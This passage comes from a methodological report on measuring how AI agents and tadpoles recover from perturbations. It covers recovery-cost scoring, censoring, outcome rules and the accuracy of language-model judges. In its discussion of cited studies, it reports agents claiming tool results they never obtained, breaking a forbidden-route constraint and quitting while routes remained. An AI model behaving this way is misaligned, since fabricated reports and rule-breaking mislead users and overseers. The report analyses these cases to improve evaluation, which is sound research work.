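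Failures can make up nearly all of the score. GLM-5.1 with the standard prompt had a recovery cost of 0.7754 on C2 tasks with hidden permanent faults. Its published recovery rate there implies that 96 of its 100 runs met the fault. Only 19 runs succeeded, so at least 77 of the 96 failed. Each failure adds 1 to the total cost, so a 78th would have pushed it above the actual total of 77.54. The 19 successful runs therefore share a cost of just 0.54, or about 0.03 each, so they wasted almost nothing. The score shows that most runs failed, but it is not evidence of many unnecessary tool calls, which is how Zhu and colleagues interpret high recovery costs under hidden faults.

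Runs that never encounter the fault also distort the average recovery cost, because they add nothing to the total but still count as runs. On the same C2 tasks and faults, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's recovery cost was 0.4471, much lower than GLM-5.1's, although it failed in 89 of 100 runs. At least 45 of those failures can't have encountered the fault, since otherwise the total cost would exceed 44.71. The remaining runs, at most 55, had an average cost of at least 0.81, and GLM-5.1's average over its 96 exposed runs was also 0.81. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's overall score was lower because so many of its runs failed before the fault could affect them.

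The formula also makes the same amount of waste look smaller after a larger perturbation. Six wasted steps lower the score by 0.43 when the best route takes 8 steps, by 0.30 when it takes 14 and by 0.21 when it takes 22. An agent that always wasted six steps would therefore seem to recover more efficiently as the wall got longer. An experimenter who varies the size of the perturbation should plot the number of wasted steps directly.

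The recovery rate has a different problem, which is that Zhu and colleagues count a justified decision to stop as a recovery. When a C1 task has a permanent fault, no route is left, and the right response is to stop and report it. That is a sensible thing to test, but it isn't goal persistence. The results for GLM-5.1 with visible permanent faults and the standard prompt show how much the levels differ:

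| Level | Success, no fault | Success, P2 | Recovery rate, P2 | Recovery cost, P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 87% | 3% | 10.4% | 0.94 |
| C2 | 77% | 67% | 69.2% | 0.28 |
| C3 | 79% | 28% | 28.3% | 0.72 |
| C4 | 60% | 32% | 33.5% | 0.73 |

At C1, GLM-5.1 almost never stopped correctly. In one published example of a C1 failure, the model kept calling later tools after a permanent error. An agent that gave up easily might have scored better at this level. GLM-5.1 kept 87% of its undisturbed successes at C2, where it could switch to a substitute, but only 35% at C3, where the alternatives were whole sequences of tools. Averaging the four levels into one recovery rate hides this difference.

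The results for permanent faults at C2, C3 and C4 are the most useful as evidence of rerouting, but even these require some caution. C2 tasks are supposed to have a substitute, yet in one published C2 example with a hidden permanent fault, the run that Zhu and colleagues classify as successful ended in a halt. Reporting arrivals and halts separately would remove the ambiguity, whether or not a halt is considered to preserve the outcome.

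### Recovering when tools change their names

Toh and colleagues counted the actions an agent needed to recover. Their simulated computer has 28 tools for jobs such as listing files and testing network connections. In each episode, an agent works through five tasks in a row, and the experimenters ran 20 episodes in each condition.

With ordinary tool names, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 25.1 actions to finish all five tasks. When the experimenters replaced the names with random codes, it needed 80.8, because it had to discover what each tool did. In the drift condition, seven of the codes also changed places between tasks, and the average rose to 152.4. The baseline for drift should be 80.8 rather than 25.1, because the agent had to learn the random codes with or without drift.

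An agent can recover from this kind of drift with a few extra calls. Suppose it calls the code that used to list files and finds that it now tests a network connection. The agent checks its notes for the code that used to test the connection and calls that next. If that code now does a third job, the agent looks up the code that used to do that job, and so on. The seven codes have moved round in a ring, so the agent finds the file-listing tool after six extra calls. Each task needs four tools, and the chance that at least one of them has moved is about 71%, so the agent takes an average of 0.71 × 6, or about 4.25, extra actions per task.

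Toh and colleagues compared 19 pairs of Gemini 3.1 Pro episodes with and without drift. In the four tasks after the first, the model used an average of 28.7 actions per task with drift, 23.7 more than the 5 that a perfect agent needs. That is 5.57 times the 4.25 extra actions that the efficient method needs.

That ratio includes some inefficiency that drift didn't cause. Without drift, Gemini 3.1 Pro still used 9.8 actions per task, so drift added 18.8 actions, or 4.4 times as many as the efficient method needs. The efficient method also assumes that the agent identified all 28 tools during the first task, but on average it had successfully used only about 21. It couldn't always have followed the ring, because its notes had gaps.

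Gemini 3.1 Pro does not seem to have used the ring. When it had an opportunity to follow the ring, it called the right code within three actions 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 5 did so slightly more often than chance, 14.1% against 10.6%. Both models usually solved the tasks anyway, by searching. Counting actions therefore showed that the agents recovered without using what they had already learned about the ring, which the success rates did not show.

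### Returning to a useful route

To time recovery until an agent makes progress again, researchers need to know which routes are useful. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) mapped the screens of ten phone apps and the actions that lead from one screen to another. For each of the 169 tasks in their benchmark, GraceBench, they marked the part of the map that contains sensible routes to the goal. A deviation begins when the agent leaves that part. Recovery latency is the number of steps from the first step of the deviation to the step that brings the agent back.

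Zhang and colleagues tested eleven models on every task, with detailed and with brief instructions, for 3,718 runs in total. They didn't inject any faults, so the agents were recovering from their own mistakes. They averaged latency only over the deviations that the agent returned from.

With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 had an average latency of 1.41 steps, and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct, a small model trained for controlling apps, had 1.69. These averages leave out deviations from which the agent never returned. GPT-5.5 returned from 59% of its deviations and GUI-Owl from 82%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculate a score called recovery ability. A return scores 1 divided by the number of steps it took, and a deviation without a return scores 0. GUI-Owl had the higher average score, 0.66 compared with 0.51 for GPT-5.5.

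GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks (63.9%) but had the lowest recovery ability (0.45). It may have faced harder recoveries, because an agent that avoids simple mistakes has only the difficult ones to recover from. Only 12% of its steps were deviations, compared with 33% for GUI-Owl. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since GLM-5.3-Flash deviated even less often and had a recovery ability of 0.56. Injecting the same perturbation into every agent's run could show how much of the difference comes from harder recoveries.

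In 1,301 runs, the agent returned to the map's useful routes after every deviation, but it completed the task in only 408 of them. Among comparable runs, agents that returned within three decisions completed the task 25.9% of the time, compared with 12.8% for the others. An experimenter who measures recovery time only until the agent resumes progress should therefore also report how many runs reached the outcome.

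### Runs that end before recovery

The 20-step median for the parcel agent, the action totals for ScrambleToolBench and the latencies for GraceBench all leave out runs that didn't recover. This can make a worse agent look faster and an improvement look like a setback. For example, when Toh and colleagues combined drift, random timeouts and strict time limits, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 178.8 actions in completed episodes but completed only 4 of 20. With a memory for storing what it had learned, it completed 10 and averaged 189.0. The average probably rose because the memory let the agent finish longer episodes that would otherwise have failed and been left out, not because it slowed the agent down.

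A parcel run censored at the 40-step limit shows that the agent needed more than 40 steps to recover. Excluding the run discards that information, and recording it as a 40-step recovery makes the agent look faster than it was.

The median time to arrive depends on whether it includes runs that don't arrive within the 40-step limit. At d = 8, 60 of the 100 parcel runs arrive, and their median is 20 steps, between the 30th and 31st arrivals. The median over all 100 runs is later, because half of them have arrived only at the 50th arrival. At d = 16, only 27 runs arrive, so the experimenter can report only that the median over all runs is more than 40 steps. The time of the 25th arrival is better for comparing doses because it can be measured at every dose.

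A Kaplan–Meier curve, a standard tool in medical research, shows the share of runs that haven't yet recovered at each moment. It starts at 1 and drops whenever a run recovers. At each of these moments, the experimenter multiplies the current height by

1 − (runs that recover now / runs still under observation just before)

If every unsuccessful run continues to step 40, the curve for the parcel agent at d = 8 falls from 1 to 0.40. The formula matters when observation of some runs ends early. Of five other invented runs, three arrive at steps 14, 16 and 20, one stops at step 18 because the simulator crashes, and one is still going at step 40.

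| Step | What happens | Runs under observation just before | Share not yet arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | One run arrives | 5 | 0.80 |
| 16 | One run arrives | 4 | 0.60 |
| 18 | The simulator crashes in one run | 3 | 0.60 |
| 20 | One run arrives | 2 | 0.30 |

The curve first falls to one half or below at step 20, so the median is 20. Dropping the crashed run from the start would give a median of 16, even though that run had gone 18 steps without arriving. The Kaplan–Meier method includes those 18 steps without assigning the run an arrival time.

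GraceBench would benefit from the same treatment. Its runs end after 15 actions, so an agent that first strays on its fourteenth has only one action left in which to return. That deviation gets a recovery ability score of zero, the same as one that lasts ten steps.

### Agents that give up

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that runs whose observation ended early would have recovered at the same rate as the runs still under observation. That is reasonable when the simulator crashes, but not when the agent gives up, because an agent that has stopped trying won't recover.

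Suppose that in 25 of the 40 failed parcel runs at d = 8 the agent gave up before step 14, and that in the other 15 it was still trying at step 40. If an experimenter treated the 25 as censored, 75 runs would remain when the first parcel could arrive. Since the parcel arrives in 60 of these, the curve would imply an arrival rate of 80% by step 40, although the true rate is 60%. Censoring the abandoned runs would therefore make the agent seem more successful than it was.

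Giving up is what statisticians call a competing event, one that prevents the event under study. The experimenter should keep runs that gave up in the total and plot two rising curves, one for the share of runs that have arrived and one for the share that have given up. In this example, the curves end at 60% and 25%, and the remaining 15% of runs are censored. For a study of goal persistence, the curve for giving up is at least as interesting as the curve for arriving.

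Models differ greatly in how their failed episodes end, and failure counts alone don't show this difference. At the low reasoning setting in the drift condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 18 episodes and quit early in every one, while Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 8 and reached the action limit in all of them. A higher limit might have turned some of Claude Sonnet 5's failures into slow recoveries, but it would not have changed the episodes that Gemini 3.1 Pro quit.

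### A robot study that censors early failures

In *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) measure recovery time in simulated assembly robots controlled by VLAs, models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In half of the runs that reach a stage where the robot makes contact with a part, the experimenters move the arm slightly, jolt it or use a part that starts out of position. Recovery time is the wall-clock time from the perturbation until the robot's intended action is back within 1.5 standard deviations of its normal action at that stage.

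Singh and colleagues treat a run as censored if the robot fails within half a second of the perturbation, if their software loses track of the stage, or if the run exceeds its time limit. They specify Kaplan–Meier curves and a median over the uncensored runs.

Exceeding the time limit is ordinary censoring. So is losing track of the stage, provided that it doesn't happen more often when the robot is in trouble. But failing within half a second is a known outcome, and close to the worst one. A robot that drops the part after a jolt has not recovered. Censoring that run removes it from the runs under observation and makes the others look more typical than they are. It should be counted in a separate curve for failures, like the parcel agent's decisions to give up.

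The median has the same weakness as the parcel agent's 20 steps. A robot that recovers quickly from easy jolts but drops everything after hard ones could have a very short median recovery time. We could avoid this by using the curve to find when half of all the perturbed runs have recovered, as long as the total includes the early failures.

The stopping rule is also a poor fit for goal persistence, because it requires a return to the usual movements. A robot that finishes the job in a new way might never meet it, while one that has lost the part but carries on with its usual movements could meet it immediately. The rule is better suited to small disturbances, after which the original movement is still the best one. The numbers in two of the study's figures are captioned "illustrative pending verification", so the study is more useful for its measurement rules than for its results.

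### Comparison with blind search

When the experimenter can't work out the best reroute, another possible yardstick is an agent that searches blindly. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define search efficiency as

log₁₀ (cost of a random walk / cost of the agent)

A score of 0 means that the agent does no better than random movement, and each additional point means that it needs a tenth as many resources. The score is meant to measure intelligence in any system with a problem to solve, including systems without a brain.

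Chis-Ciure and Levin apply the measure to an amoeba following a chemical signal and to the flatworm that regrows its head in a barium solution. They estimate that these organisms are between two hundred and a sextillion (10^21) times more efficient than a random search, which gives scores of about 2.3 to 21. The larger figure presumably belongs to the flatworm, which has an enormous number of possible patterns of gene activity to search. They call their assumptions conservative, meaning that the estimates should understate the organisms' intelligence.

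The result depends heavily on what the experimenter includes in the search space. If the parcel agent is in a corridor 6 steps from room A, with no wall in the way and a dead end m squares behind it, it reaches the room in 6 steps. A walker that moves forwards or backwards at random from the same square needs an average of (m + 6)² − m² steps, because it keeps wandering into the empty part of the corridor.

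| Empty squares behind the agent | Average steps for a random walk | Search efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1,236 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 12,036 | 3.3 |

The agent does the same thing in all three cases and never enters the squares behind it. With 100 of them, it already matches the two-hundredfold estimate. Scores can rise much faster when the space consists of combinations. Seventy on–off switches have about a sextillion possible settings, so a system that goes straight to the one correct setting would score around 21 against a search that tried settings at random. If most of the switches didn't affect the outcome, or if the system's structure ruled out most of the settings, the same behaviour would score much lower. Conservative assumptions about the resources each step uses can't make up for a search space that is far too large.

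The choice matters less when comparing two agents on the same problem. If one agent takes 20 steps and another takes 40, their scores differ by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, however many steps a random walk would take, but the agents can be compared just as well by their step counts alone.

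## When a rerouted result counts as the same outcome

In the invented parcel example, a run succeeds if the parcel reaches room A. Suppose that in 12 of the 73 failed runs at d = 16, the agent left the parcel in the room next to A. The experimenter has to decide whether the agent in those runs reached the same outcome by other means or settled for a different one.

No two end states are identical, so comparing them more closely doesn't settle whether a rerouted result counts as the same outcome. Even in two successful baseline runs, the agent may put the parcel down on different squares or finish at different steps. Every grader ignores most such differences and compares only a description of the end state that the experimenter chooses, such as "the parcel is in room A". Choosing "the parcel is on the right floor" instead would turn many failures into successes, while "the parcel is on the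 desk" would turn many successes into failures.

Deciding whether two results count as the same outcome is harder in these experiments than in an ordinary test, because the agent is supposed to act differently after the perturbation. The grader has to ignore differences that come only from taking another route, but count those that change the outcome.

### Four outcome rules

Most outcome rules are one of four kinds. Under an exact rule, the final state must match the target in every detail the description includes. The parcel rule has been exact so far, and its description includes only the room. Under a tolerance rule, the final state may differ from the target by up to a stated amount, here one room. Under a purpose rule, a run succeeds if the requester gets what they wanted, which here means the recipient has the parcel today. A constrained rule adds limits on side effects and on the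 means the agent may use, such as a ban on one of the doors.

The table applies all four to the parcel. The recipient works in room A and will find anything left there, but has no reason to look next door. The corridor runs just outside room A.

| What happened to the parcel (invented) | Exact | Within one room | Purpose | Purpose with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in room A | Success | Success | Success | Success |
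| Left next door | Failure | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Handed to the recipient in the corridor | Failure | Success | Success | Success |
| Brought into room A through the forbidden door | Success | Success | Success | Failure |

These rules can't be ranked from strict to lenient. Only the exact rule rejects the handover in the corridor, which the recipient may well prefer to a parcel on the floor, but it accepts the parcel that came through the forbidden door. A grader who sees only the final state can't tell which door the agent used, unless the forbidden one set off an alarm.

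The purpose rule is closest to what the requester cares about, but it often depends on facts outside the simulation. If the agent leaves a note saying that the parcel is next door, the recipient will get it and the run succeeds. The purpose rule is also the easiest to bend after seeing the results, since researchers can nearly always think of a purpose that a given end state would serve.

An agent that uses the forbidden door after its original route fails is still trying to reach room A, and the experiment is meant to detect that persistence. Scoring the run as a failure would hide the persistence, while scoring it as a success would hide the broken rule, which may be what worries a safety researcher most. The experimenter should therefore record separately whether the agent arrived and whether it broke a constraint.

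### How the rule changes the half-success dose

If the experimenter accepts the 12 next-door deliveries, successes at d = 16 rise from 27 to 39. Assume for now that no next-door deliveries occurred at other doses. With 60 successes at d = 8 and a half-success level of 45, interpolation on a log scale gives:

- Room A only: (60 − 45) / (60 − 27) = 0.45, so the dose is 8 × 2^0.45, or about 11 steps.
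- Next door accepted: (60 − 45) / (60 − 39) = 0.71, so the dose is 8 × 2^0.71, or about 13 steps.

The curve also looks gentler. The two-point fit that gave a steepness h of 2.2 now gives about 1.4.

A shift of two steps is about as large as the sampling uncertainty in the original estimate, which ranged from roughly 9 to 13 steps. More runs would shrink that uncertainty but would not reduce the difference between the two rules.

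The experimenter also has to check the baseline runs for deliveries to the room next door. If 5 of the 10 failed baseline runs ended there, the agent sometimes confuses the two rooms even without a wall, and the wall probably accounts for only about 7 of the 12 next-door deliveries at d = 16. Applying the lenient rule to both sets of runs would give a retention of 39/95, or 0.41, at that dose. Applying it only to the perturbed runs would give 39/90, or 0.43, because it would count the agent's ordinary mistakes as recoveries.

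### A tolerance measured on tadpoles

A tolerance of one room is arbitrary. Biologists who study whether a deformed animal returns to normal have a better basis for their tolerance, because they can measure how much normal animals differ from one another.

In *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012) caused a wide range of facial defects in developing frogs by knocking down a protein that pumps hydrogen ions across cell membranes. This altered the cells' voltage, acidity and gene activity. They then tracked the tadpoles with geometric morphometrics, which compares shapes and positions numerically. Misshapen jaws and branchial arches, the structures that support the gills, returned towards normal in both shape and relative position, but other defects remained.

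Levin later emphasized that the displaced organs move along unusual paths, and over different distances, to form a normal face. Those unusual paths support calling this a reroute, because organs that only made their usual movements late would show delayed growth. *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, a later study of defects that don't correct themselves, reported that it was still unclear how the tissue detects that something is out of place.

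A follow-up shows in more detail how such a comparison works. Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, disturbed embryos in four ways: with ethanol, with the drugs thioridazine and ICI 118,551, or with a molecule that hinders cartilage formation. For all but the ICI 118,551 group, they measured three features at successive stages of growth:

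- the ratio of each eye's length to its width
- the angle between each nostril and the midline of the head
- the angle between each corner of the mouth and the midline

The researchers compared each treated group with untreated tadpoles at the same stage. These controls serve as the equivalent of baseline runs in agent experiments. They are necessary because a normal face changes as the tadpole grows, so there is no fixed target to compare with.

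The thioridazine group improved most. Between stages 45 and 49, both before metamorphosis, its average difference from controls in eye ratio fell from 0.20 to 0.07 on the left and from 0.17 to 0.06 on the right. The nostril angles began more than 10° from normal and ended less than 3° away. By the end, the mouth angles were statistically indistinguishable from those of controls.

A significance test is a poor way to set the tolerance for recovery, because its result depends on how many animals are tested and how much they vary, as well as how far they are from normal. The thioridazine group's nostril angles were within 3° of normal at stage 49 but still differed significantly from it. In the ethanol and cartilage groups, the nostril angles never differed from normal by more than 5°. Their left nostril angles were not significantly different from normal at stage 45 but were at stage 49, because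 the tadpoles in every group had become more alike and the test could detect a smaller difference. By this standard, the animals would have got worse without moving any farther from normal. In an experiment with few enough tadpoles, almost any face would count as recovered, because the test could detect only very large differences.

The experimenter can avoid both problems by setting a tolerance in degrees in advance, based on the spread among controls at the same stage. If the tolerance covers 95% of controls, 5% of normal animals will fail, which the experimenter can use as the baseline failure rate.

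The choice of features matters as much as the tolerance. Pinet and colleagues used ratios and angles to compare heads of different sizes. In the cartilage group, the left eye's shape became indistinguishable from normal, but the eye stayed small. In the same group, the right mouth angle moved closer to normal while the left one moved away. Measuring only the right side of the mouth would have shown a recovery and missed the new defect on the left. An average can also hide differences within one animal. In one tadpole treated with thioridazine, a misshapen eye improved greatly while the other did not.

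Pinet and colleagues also graded the facial cartilage of all four groups as normal, moderately malformed or severely malformed. At least 90% of controls were normal at every stage. In the cartilage group, the share of malformed tadpoles fell from about 80% to 43%. Dividing the share of normal animals by the 90% for controls gives a score similar to retention, which rose from about 0.2 to 0.6. Severe malformations fell from over 60% to 13% in the thioridazine group and from 24% to 12% in the ethanol group.

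Of the tadpoles treated with ICI 118,551, 90 to 98% had severely malformed or missing cartilage at every stage. Pinet and colleagues infer that tadpoles at this age can reshape existing cartilage but cannot grow missing cartilage. If so, these tadpoles are like a parcel agent in a building with no open route left, and their failure is little evidence of whether the corrective process was still running.

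### Final states and goal tests

The comparison is easier in software because a program can read the final state exactly. In τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, an agent talks to a customer and changes records on the customer's behalf. A run passes if the database ends up with the right records, whatever sequence of calls produced them.

The database doesn't record whether the agent followed all its instructions. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a language model judge ranked two agents on τ-bench's retail tasks in the opposite order to the benchmark, which scored them nine points apart. The paper tentatively attributes this to a difference in criteria. The benchmark rewards the right database state (an exact rule, in this report's terms), while the judge was instructed to look for full compliance with the company's policy (a constrained rule).

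Robot simulators usually have a goal predicate, a small program that checks certain facts, such as whether the red cube is in the left bin, and ignores the rest of the scene. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Recovery*, used such predicates to test CoRe, a program that helps a robot-control model recover from disturbances. In one set of tasks, the instruction changed partway through, for example from picking up one cube to pushing another. Changing the goal is a different test from blocking a route, but both raise the same grading problem.

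The new goal may already be met when the instruction changes, in which case the robot would succeed by doing nothing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues discarded such episodes, along with any in which the switch never happened, and replaced them with the next random layout. They did this the same way for every method. In the parcel example, the experimenter would have to discard any run in which the parcel was already in room A when the wall appeared. This check uses only the state at the moment of the perturbation, so the agent's response doesn't affect which runs are discarded.

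The simulator checked the goal at every step, not just at the end. Under such a rule, an agent that carried the parcel into room A and straight out again could count as successful. If the parcel has to stay there, the predicate should be true at the end of the run or for some minimum time.

A predicate can also be satisfied by a route the robot couldn't have taken. In a second set of tasks, the experimenters knocked the arm, moved or toppled an object, or made the gripper drop it. CoRe's recovery plan often involved putting objects back, which the experimenters did in these tasks by editing the simulator's state instead of using the arm. The robot therefore couldn't have carried out some of the recoveries itself, for example because a toppled book was too wide for the gripper.

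To correct for this, Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran 900 separate grasping trials and weighted each success by the chance that the arm could have handled the objects involved. For the best robot-control model, average success fell from 88.2% to 81.9%. Comparing the two figures is useful because they cover the same end states and differ only in the rule about how those states are reached.

### Subgoals fixed before the run

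The final state may also not be enough to judge the outcome if a task has several parts that must be done in order. *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) includes 99 tasks for teams of one to three simulated robots, such as sorting a warehouse or delivering items. Each task has an undisturbed version and up to four disturbed ones, in which skills fail, the user changes the assignment, an urgent job interrupts the work, or several of these happen together. Each version is worded in three ways, for a total of 1,254 episodes.

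Each episode's specification lists the required subgoals before the run. If the robot has to stop job X, do job Y and then return to X, the list splits X into the part due before the interruption, X₁, and the remainder, X₂:

X₁ → Y → X₂

The agent learns about Y only when the interruption arrives, but the grader has the full list of subgoals from the start. A program checks the simulator's state for each subgoal and, where order or method matters, also checks the log of actions. This lets the grader distinguish an agent that returns to X from one that finishes Y and stops. In the multi-robot tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 12 of the 21 jobs it should have resumed. A small model that Bernat and colleagues trained on tasks like the benchmark's completed none of its 12.

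Some of the benchmark's rules restrict the form of a response as well as its result. If the specification requires an action and the agent writes a message instead, the run fails. That is sensible when the agent falsely reports that the job is done, but an agent that paused to ask a reasonable question would fail too.

Bernat and colleagues measure robustness by pairing each disturbed episode with its undisturbed version:

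conditional robustness = pairs in which both runs succeed / pairs in which the undisturbed run succeeds

Conditional robustness is close to retention but usually lower, because it excludes disturbed runs that succeed where the undisturbed run failed. If the invented parcel runs at d = 8 are paired independently, both runs would succeed in 54 of 100 pairs. Conditional robustness would be 54/90, or 0.60, compared with a retention of 0.67. Two undisturbed runs would score only 0.90 by the same measure, because runs under identical conditions can have different outcomes.

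Open questions, such as how many items are in storage, have no state to test, so Bernat and colleagues used a small language model, gpt-oss-20b, as the judge throughout. It received the question, a rule for that episode and the agent's answer. Rejected answers accounted for 19.6% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures but only 5.2% of Gemini Robotics ER 2's, so errors by the judge could affect one model's score much more than the other's.

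### Language models as judges

A judge that makes mistakes can change the shape of a dose-response curve even if it is equally accurate at every dose. Let a be the share of true successes that the judge accepts and b the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. If the true success rate is s, the judge reports

reported success = b + (a − b) × s

Every reported drop in success is therefore the true drop multiplied by a − b. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the parcel agent's true successes and 20% of its failures. The reported baseline falls from 90% to 83%, while the reported success rate at d = 16 rises from 27% to 39%. Retention at d = 16 rises from 0.30 to 0.47, and the half-success dose moves from about 11 steps to about 15. The judge's errors distort the result more than accepting all 12 next-door deliveries did.

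Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found much worse distortion in real data. The study replaces earlier versions, known as AgentProp-Bench, and withdraws several of their claims. The agents used simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. In the perturbed runs, Gurram's software intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one part of it with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent then received the weather for Manchester and had to notice the mistake.

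Gurram compared three ways of grading the same runs. The simplest looked for words from a stored reference answer in the agent's answer. In the second, a panel of three language models compared the two answers and took a majority vote. The reference answers were often only descriptions, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". The third, a program, worked out which tool calls the request needed, what they should have returned and what state they should have left behind, then checked the agent's actions and answer against these.

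The table converts Gurram's error rates for 1,085 pairs of runs into success rates and retention.

| Grader | Success, undisturbed | Success, perturbed | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program checking calls, state and answer | 47.6% | 25.5% | 0.54 |
| Majority of three language models | 32.8% | 30.3% | 0.92 |
| Word matching | 65.0% | 68.2% | 1.05 |

The agents lost nearly half of their successes when graded by the program but almost none when graded by the panel of language models, largely because the panel rejected most answers in both conditions. Word matching made the perturbation look slightly helpful, since an answer about the wrong city can still contain words from the reference. Anyone using only the panel or word matching would have concluded that these agents were robust.

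Gurram also compared the judges with three human annotators, who graded 100 of the perturbed runs. Agreement between a judge and the annotators' majority ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Changing only the prompt moved a single judge's κ by 0.23 to 0.39. Gurram wrote the best prompt after looking at this sample, so 0.72 is probably too high.

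Agreeing with human annotators doesn't prove that a judge is accurate either. The annotators agreed closely with each other (κ of 0.88), but they saw the same vague references as the judges. The program disagreed with the annotators' majority in 18 of the 85 runs it could check. When Gurram compared those cases with what the tools should have returned, the program was right in 16, the annotators in none, and two were ambiguous. In four of the annotators' mistakes, the agent had rightly refused to do something, such as book a slot that was already taken. The reference was written as if the booking had gone through.

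The program requires the agent to repeat the altered call correctly, as well as give an answer that the right data supports. The first requirement is debatable. Among the 286 pairs in which only the perturbed run failed, about 20 of the perturbed runs had an acceptable answer but no corrected call, and would have been successes if only the answer counted. Requiring the corrected call seems better for measuring recovery, since an agent that never made it can have been right only by luck, although a user who asked for the weather would not notice the difference.

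The simple formula above assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same across conditions, which may not be true. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* reports that an unchanged judge's errors can vary with the agent and the task. On one benchmark, judges wrongly accepted more failures on tasks that most other agents solved, and on another they accepted fewer. On SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, the judges ranked agents fairly well overall. But in 8 of 33 comparisons where the reference scores showed no clear difference, a judge's scores showed a significant improvement.

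A larger dose tends to produce longer and stranger runs, so a judge's accuracy may well change with the dose. The experimenter should check the judge against verified results at every dose, including zero. Gurram's human labels come only from perturbed runs, so they can't show whether the judges were better or worse on undisturbed ones. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) is closer to the design needed, since it varies task difficulty in controlled steps and tests judges both with and without the correct answer.

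Sometimes the recorded verdict contradicts the judge's own explanation. *AJ-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a paper and rename it but never renamed anything. The judge looked for the renamed file, found that it didn't exist and wrote that the agent had not created it, yet the recorded verdict was a pass. Perhaps the judge ran out of tokens or the software read the wrong part of its output. Reading a few dozen verdicts next to the judge's explanations would catch this kind of error with little effort.

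### Aborts, partial results and substitutes

An abort is justified if a solver or a scripted check confirms that no permitted route was left. Justified aborts should have their own category, separate from success and failure, whereas ToolMaze credits them as recovery. An agent that stops while a permitted route is still open has given up.

Partial completion is worth scoring separately when the parts have some value alone and the experimenter listed them beforehand. Bernat and colleagues report both the success rate and the average share of subgoals completed. On missions that needed 46 to 65 successful actions, their specially trained model completed the whole task in 30% of episodes but achieved 53% of the subgoals on average. Someone who needs a warehouse sorted would care about that difference. But a parcel that ends up two squares from room A should get no partial credit, because it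 is no more use to the recipient than one that never left the start.

A substitute is a result that differs from the one requested but may serve some of the same purpose, such as a parcel left next door instead of in room A. It belongs in its own category when the experimenter can't tell whether the requester would accept it. It also helps to record whether the agent disclosed the change. The recipient can fetch the parcel or complain if the agent says where it is, but will look in the wrong place if the agent reports a delivery to room A.

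Gurram's program sorts failures in roughly this way. The categories are more informative than the drop in success, which counts a refusal the same as an invented result even though only the invented result misleads the user. Of the 286 pairs in which only the perturbed run failed, 157 ended with the wrong value uncorrected. Another 48 were incomplete, 39 ended in a refusal, and in 27 the agent claimed results it had never obtained. The remaining 15 had wrong values in the answer or calls that the tools rejected.

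All these runs should stay in the total, or an agent could improve its success rate by giving up whenever a task looks difficult.

### Fixing the rule and reporting it

Experimenters have to fix the outcome rule before the runs, including the tolerance, the forbidden means, the treatment of aborts and the exact wording of any judge's prompt. Pilot runs can reveal unexpected results, such as the handover in the corridor, but they should not then count as data. Gurram fixed some rules in advance but developed parts of the grading program while looking at the runs it would grade, and acknowledges the risk.

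The reference answers need checking too. In Gurram's benchmark, the stored sequence of correct tool calls contradicted the request in 360 of the 945 tasks that the program could grade, for instance by naming a different product. Grading against those sequences would have lowered the measured success rate in undisturbed runs from 46.8% to 27.5%. None of 20 smaller changes to the grading rules, such as whether different ways of writing a time count as the same, moved the rate by more than 2.7 points. Experimenters would probably gain more from auditing the answers than from refining the tolerance.

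Graders, human or model, should not know which runs were perturbed. A grader who knows an agent faced a 16-step detour may be generous about a parcel left next door and strict about the same result in a baseline run. The full transcript will reveal the condition even if the label is hidden, because it will mention the wall. One solution is to show graders only the final state and the agent's last message from each run, with the runs in random order, and have a program check separately for forbidden doors and other violations. The experimenter can also ask graders to guess each run's condition. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

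The same rule must then apply to every run, with or without a perturbation. Experimenters can easily break it by accident because they tend to inspect the failures that interest them. If they reread the 73 failures at d = 16 and reclassify 12 as successes, they must also reread the 10 baseline failures and the failures at every dose in between.

Where reasonable people could disagree about the rule, the simplest approach is to choose a strict and a lenient version in advance and report results under both. Gurram scored 1,040 runs both ways, and the success rate was 41.5% with the full check and 49.4% when only the answer was checked. For the parcel agent, the half-success dose would be about 11 steps if only room A counts and about 13 if the room next door counts too. A second agent with a half-success dose of 12 steps under both rules would cope better with the wall than the parcel agent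 under the strict rule and worse under the lenient one, so the ranking would depend on whether the recipient would accept delivery next door.

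## What a graded response shows about having a goal

In the invented parcel example, the agent delivers 60 of 100 parcels to room A when the wall adds 8 steps and 27 when it adds 16. Anyone who concludes from such figures that the agent is pursuing delivery relies on an argument like this one:

1. As the dose rises, the agent keeps tending towards the same outcome.
2. It changes its means to suit the obstacle.
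3. Chance and habit don't explain the first two observations.
4. Therefore the agent is pursuing the outcome.

The argument can't be a proof, because there may be explanations nobody has considered. Its strength depends mostly on how well the experimenter has tested the third premise.

### A steady outcome and a change of means

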